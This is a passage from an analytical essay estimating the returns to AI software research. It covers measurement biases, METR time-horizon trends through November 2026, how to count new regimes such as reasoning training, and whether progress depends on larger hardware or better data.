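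If, hypothetically, software improved tenfold a year for checkable research tasks and threefold for the rest, and each kind made up half the work, the average improvement would be 1.7 log points a year. With staff growth of 0.86 log points a year, r would be 2.0, whereas the checkable tasks alone would give 2.7. The true r would be lower than 2.0 if slow progress on research judgement also slowed the rest of the work.

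### Errors that make r look too low

Leaving out AI agents' labour makes r look too high, but counting it can make r look too low, because a surge in yearly effort raises the cumulative total only gradually.

Suppose that a laboratory's effort has grown by 0.86 log points a year for a long time, and that AI labour then doubles the rate to 1.72 for one year. Yearly effort grows 5.6-fold, but the laboratory has a large stock of past work, so cumulative effort grows only 3.3-fold, or 1.19 log points. If the true r is 1.5, software improves by 1.79 log points. The estimates would be:

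| How the researcher counts effort | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative effort, including AI | 1.79 ÷ 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Yearly effort, including AI | 1.79 ÷ 1.72 | 1.0 |
| Yearly effort, people only | 1.79 ÷ 0.86 | 2.1 |

This is the opposite of the effect in a new field. Reasoning research at a leading company could face both effects at once, with little past work of its own and a sudden supply of AI labour.

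The surge at Anthropic was large and unexpected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's study as showing that AI had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

Gains also lag behind the work that produces them. This delay doesn't affect the estimate when effort grows steadily, because gains and effort each grow at the same rate every year, but it lowers the estimate after a surge in effort. If research in the example takes six months to improve a model, software gains only 1.42 log points during the year of the surge, and dividing by yearly effort gives an r of 0.8 instead of the true 1.5. dprkay expects some time to pass between a model becoming available and its effect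 on later progress, so the delay may be substantial.

Many post-training gains also go unmeasured. A model may become better at editing prose or deciding which experiment to run without improving on any benchmark in the estimate. Such tasks are hard to verify, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad included general techniques for improving models on tasks of this kind.

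Gains can also go unmeasured on checkable tasks once a test becomes too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks were nearly saturated by then, so they could barely distinguish between strong models. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

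These omissions lower the estimate of r only if the missing gains grow during the period. If unmeasured improvements add another 0.3 log points a year and staff growth is 0.86, the estimate is too low by about 0.35. A large improvement that arrived before the period began does not affect the estimate.

### The forecast of a slowdown

If the fast trend depended on cheap increases in reinforcement learning compute, it should slow when those increases end. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, forecast this slowdown. It estimated that time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, doubling every 3.5 months, up from about 3-fold a year before 2024. Its best guess was that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to the old 7-month doubling time by 2027.

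The author thought the rapid increase in reinforcement learning compute could probably last no more than about another year, because a company can multiply that compute cheaply only while it is a small share of the budget. Epoch AI had made a similar calculation in 2025. It expected reasoning compute to reach the level of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and then to grow only as fast as total training compute, about 4-fold a year.

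Under the forecast, models would keep the earlier gains. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months give almost 7 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old pace, so horizons would remain about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. The author also allowed that AI might instead become useful enough in research to speed up progress further.

Some readers thought the slowdown had already begun. One commented that the horizon for 80 percent success had risen quickly as reinforcement learning grew, then returned to its earlier slope after o3. Claude Opus 4.6 looked exceptional at 50 percent success, but at 80 percent it lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Some METR staff suspected that noise had raised the recent 50 percent figures. However, METR describes the 50 and 80 percent trends as very similar on its page.

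In the second half of 2025, Epoch AI predicted that algorithmic returns to reasoning would stay high for at least another year, because the field was so new that researchers had probably not yet found many of the easy improvements.

### No slowdown by November 2026

METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that the exponential trend has continued. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

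A doubling time fitted to several years of data could hide a slowdown in the last few months, so it helps to compare individual models. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Ten months later, the best model would have reached about 13 hours if horizons doubled every 7 months, or about 36 hours if they doubled every 3.5 months. The second figure is much closer to the 40 hours or so in a working week. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

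The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. The new set has much longer tasks, and most of their human completion times are estimates. If the estimates for week-long tasks were twice the true times, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40. That would be two doublings in 10 months, or one every 5 months, which is about halfway between the fast trend and the old one.

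Errors in the human times don't necessarily change the trend much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and uncertain completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, even though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler didn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the true doubling time could differ from the estimate.

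The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to relate human completion time to difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rises steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier horizons probably overstated how much the models improved. The uneven scale can't explain the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already well past 30 minutes. A trend that kept its pace beyond 30 minutes is stronger evidence of continued progress than the doubling time alone.

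The forecast could still come true in 2027. It also depended on reinforcement learning taking up a sizable share of compute, and outsiders can't tell how far the leading companies have met that condition. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports one clear case, in which Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, disclosed that it had used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. Cursor's compute budget may be a poor guide to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

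### What the pace of progress reveals about r

With a constant r, steadily growing research effort should eventually produce steady progress. If progress slowed while research effort kept growing at its old rate, that would suggest recent estimates of r were too high. For example, if software progress fell from 10-fold to 5-fold a year while staff and compute kept growing by 1.15 log points a year, the estimate would fall from 2.0 to 1.4. The extra 0.6 would have come from easy early discoveries or from the rapid increase in reinforcement learning compute.

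The timing of a slowdown would help to identify its cause. If progress slowed just as reinforcement learning reached a large share of compute, the compute budget would be the likelier cause. If it slowed earlier, researchers may have used up the easy ideas. A slowdown would be much weaker evidence about r if companies had cut back research or held back their best models, or if the tests had become too easy.

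The lack of a slowdown is harder to interpret, because other sources of progress grew at the same time. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026, and AI agents began supplying a large amount of research labour. Either could have kept the trend going while gains from reinforcement learning weakened. If AI assistance made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and the total speed-up was 2, everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.2. Even if that whole factor came from higher returns, an r of 1.5 would have risen to only about 1.8.

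Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar view by dividing the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's study shows that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He now considers the last stage, which corresponds most closely to r, only a little stronger, because some of the recent speed-up, including the part from reinforcement learning, happened because progress became easier, without a matching increase in effort.

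Davidson argues that because progress sped up, anyone who doubts AI's contribution must instead raise their estimate of the returns. But a one-time gain or a shift of compute into reinforcement learning could also speed up progress without raising the long-run returns. METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's total training compute, but this doesn't rule out a shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would leave the total unchanged. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR also found no sign of strong diminishing returns, which is evidence against the view that the easy gains have already run out.

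## Should occasional new regimes be part of the long-run estimate?

Reasoning training began a new regime in 2024, a period in which much of the progress comes from one kind of method. Counting its gains over a short window can make r too high, but leaving them out can make it too low, because rare large changes have always contributed to the long-run trend. For example, the pretraining trend behind most estimates includes the gains from the Transformer and would be slower without them.

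Aaron Scher compared reasoning training to the Transformer in a discussion under his post on catch-up progress. Rohin Shah had said that the post's rates were too high, partly because later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. Scher asked how that differed from objecting to an older study because its later models were more likely to use the Transformer. He considered both reasoning training and the Transformer to be algorithmic progress. He saw one possible difference, that a reasoning model may save training compute only by using more compute when it runs. Shah replied that this was the reason for his objection.

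The average should include gains from reasoning training, but on fixed hardware it should also account for the extra compute that reasoning models use when they run. If deducting that compute shrinks a tenfold gain to 3.2-fold, the gain counts as 1.15 log points instead of 2.3.

### Is reasoning an efficiency gain at all?

Byrnes goes further than Shah in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He divides algorithmic progress into five kinds and puts reasoning in the last:

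- **Improvements to the core learning algorithm.** Apart from the Transformer and well-chosen settings for it, he thinks these have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.
- **Methods that let models handle long texts.** He considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
- **Optimizations for a particular hardware setup.** These have a ceiling, since a company can't use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity.
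- **Better data**, including distillation from larger models.
- **Changes that he thinks can't really be expressed as efficiency.** Examples are fine-tuning on human feedback, reasoning, tools, and the ability to handle more than text.

With research staff growing by 0.86 log points a year, the first kind alone would give an r of only about 0.3.

One commenter objected that fine-tuning and reasoning training do have an efficiency value, because a small model with them can match a larger model without them. The compute-equivalent gain is based on the same reasoning. Byrnes answered that he hadn't meant to play these changes down, but was asking whether they could explain the published claims of exponential efficiency growth. A trend based on next-word prediction doesn't include them.

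The commenter is right about any task on which a large enough plain model would reach the same score. Byrnes's category fits tasks that no plain model could do at any size. For those tasks, an r measured in training compute leaves out the gain.

### One new regime is one observation

Even if we count the gains from reasoning in full, we can infer little from them about how often such changes happen. Epoch AI has found only one acceleration in its capability index, in April 2024.

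Suppose new regimes arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and that one arrived in the past eight years. The usual 90 percent confidence interval for the average wait then runs from 1.7 to 156 years. If each regime is worth a factor of 10, and staff grows by 0.86 log points a year, new regimes could add between 0.02 and 1.6 to r. If the Transformer also counts, two regimes have arrived in the 14 years since 2012, but the average wait could still be between 2 and 39 years.

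The size of the next gain is just as uncertain. A regime that brings a 3x gain would add less than half as much to r as one that brings a 10x gain.

### A regime every four or eight years

A middle course is to include new regimes at an assumed average rate. The figures that follow are an illustration, not an estimate. A tenfold gain is 2.3 log points, so if one arrives every four years, it adds

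2.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.67

to r. If one arrives every eight years, it adds about 0.33. The Transformer dates from 2017 and the first reasoning models from 2024, so the only gap on record is seven years.

Adding these figures to an r based on pretraining would count some progress twice, because the trend of 1.1 log points a year already includes the Transformer. Removing it first leaves 0.88 log points a year of ordinary progress at Ho and colleagues' estimate of its share, 20 percent, or 0.31 at the 72 percent in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. With staff growth of 0.86, r becomes:

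| Transformer's share of past gains | No new regimes | One every eight years | One every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 72% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

A different estimate of the Transformer's share changes r about as much as going from no new regimes to one every four years. The values of r in the table also count only staff as research input, while the supply of chips grows. If research input includes compute as well, and labour's share is a half, the highest value falls from 1.7 to about 0.6.

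A long-run average also doesn't show when new regimes arrive. If they arrive at random every four years on average, there is a 61 percent chance that none arrives in the next two years. At one every eight years, the chance is 78 percent. In the table's most favourable case, a feedback loop would run with an r of about 1.0, rather than 1.7, until the next regime began. If r were 0.4 during that wait, progress would slow considerably, and a new regime might come too late to start an acceleration.

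### Retraining old models

These calculations assume that new regimes arrive as time passes, but on fixed hardware their arrival depends on what produces them. If they come from more research, AI systems doing the research could find them sooner. If they depend on ever larger computers, they would stop arriving when the supply of chips stopped growing.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied this question for pretraining. They wanted to explain Ho and colleagues' finding that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a factor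 of 21.7, but the changes together improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes to see whether the gap between them grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Ten times as much compute removed about 19 percent of the Transformer's avoidable loss and 14 percent of the LSTM's. A Transformer without several of the newer components improved with scale almost as fast as the modern version, so those components gave about the same benefit at every size.

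Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the results were:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Chinchilla rule, which trains smaller models on more text than the rule before it | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All the other changes | 2.6-fold | No, by assumption or in small tests |
| Total | 3,360-fold | |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total in log points. The total is equivalent to growth of about 0.74 log points a year, which gives an r of 0.86 at staff growth of 0.86. If models had stayed at a tiny 10^16 operations, efficiency might have risen only 20-fold over the period, and r would be about 0.3. The extra 0.5 or so came from applying a few good ideas on larger computers.

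The evidence for this is limited, because the largest model had only 29 million parameters. Small errors in the measured slopes lead to large errors in the total gain over such a long extrapolation. If the difference between the slopes is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, the total gain falls to 485-fold or rises to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in either case. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues also didn't test better data experimentally.

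Their most useful result for r doesn't depend on the exact slopes. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year, using more compute each time. The model's efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, which would give an r of about 0.6. They assume the model is twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every scale, so against that baseline the growth rate and r are both zero. The company discovers nothing in either case, and zero is the right answer once its compute stops growing.

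The assumed factor of 2 may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts over ordinary Transformers also grows with compute. If so, even a comparison with recent designs would count some hardware growth as software progress.

### Did reasoning have to wait for larger models?

The retraining experiments cover methods up to 2023 and, as one of the researchers noted under Byrnes's post, exclude reinforcement learning. The evidence on reasoning training is less direct.

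In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on the history of these methods, gives some support for this, since it reports that such training seems to have become practical only with models from about 2024 onwards.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 64 attempts have less than a 1 percent chance of producing a right answer. If it solves the problem once in 20 attempts, the chance is 96 percent. A small improvement in the starting model can therefore determine whether the training works at all, and the result looks like a sudden new regime.

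However, a starting model can be better without being larger. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work partly because better data made models good enough to earn some reward from the start. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020. This shows that a model can now learn to reason without a larger training run of its own. But gpt-oss-20b may have learned from the output of larger models, so it doesn't prove that anyone could have invented reasoning training on the computers of 2020.

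Tillman thinks reasoning training probably depends on scale to some extent, since it seems to stop improving small models much earlier than large ones. But he says nobody has conclusive evidence. A clean test would be hard to design, because the main benefit of reinforcement learning may be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

### Gains from better data

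Ho acknowledges, against his own argument, that even if new training methods need larger computers, better data and reinforcement learning environments may not. He points out that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Some of the Claude models that Kaplan described advanced the frontier in 2026 with less training compute than Grok 3 used in 2025, so progress doesn't always need a record training run.

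Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on the combinations at fixed compute and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer methods reduced it 3.7-fold.

These gains do not come from larger training runs, but they are modest. Using the newest data and methods together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the two separate gains. The yearly improvement is 0.45 log points, which gives an r of about 0.5 at staff growth of 0.86.

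The figure could be too low for today's models, because some methods help only at larger scales. It could also be too high, since Patel and Han think careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. Most of the data they tested was also a better selection from the same web pages, and gains from reselecting those pages can't continue forever. They didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning environments, the sources that matter most to Ho's counterpoint. Ho allows that better data may also help more at larger scales.

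However, automated researchers may be well suited to data work. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that they could find many improvements of this kind by trying different data and measuring the results. Each trial would still take compute, but not necessarily more than the last.

### What this means for r on fixed hardware

In the illustration, a new regime brings a tenfold gain every four years, which adds 0.67 to r under past conditions. How much of that increase would remain on fixed hardware depends on what a new regime requires.

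Suppose first that a new regime requires only research. With staff growth of 0.86 log points a year, cumulative effort grows about 31-fold in four years, so each regime takes a 31-fold increase in effort. If AI researchers supplied that increase in one year, the next regime would arrive in one year instead of four. In that case, the full 0.67 belongs in r, and we can infer little from the long average wait about the wait during an explosion.

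Now suppose that a new regime requires larger training runs. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, each regime requires a roughly 310-fold increase. On fixed hardware that increase never happens, so new regimes contribute nothing and any r that includes past regimes is too high. Whitfill and colleagues assume that software progress follows from investment in compute, and they note that their model rules out a software-only singularity. Because this result follows from the assumption, it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

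Between these extremes, a new regime may require a more capable starting model, and either better chips or better software could provide the improvement. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and software improves threefold a year, effective compute grows by about 2.5 log points a year, of which software supplies 1.1. A threshold that takes four years to reach at that rate would take a little over nine years without growth in hardware.

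| What a new regime requires | Added to r while hardware grows | Added to r on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| More research | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A more capable starting model | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Larger training runs | 0.67 | 0 |

These figures still don't include the discount for a fixed supply of experiment compute, which applies even to regimes that come from research alone.

The middle row best fits what is known about reasoning training, because the method needs a model that sometimes succeeds and software can help produce one. Davidson and Houlden's discount for fixed hardware would leave 0.38 of the 0.67, close to the figure in that row, but it comes from image recognition and wasn't designed for rare regimes. Ho thinks most existing estimates overstate r because they don't treat larger training runs as a source of software progress.

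The past may also be a poor guide in the other direction. Tillman compares methods that depend on scale to pools, each of which opens when computers become large enough. If companies had just expanded their hardware when AI took over the research, a new pool might be almost untouched, and progress could be fast for a while even without more chips. If researchers had already worked at the same scale for years, they would probably have found the easiest methods, and r could be lower than any long-run average suggests.
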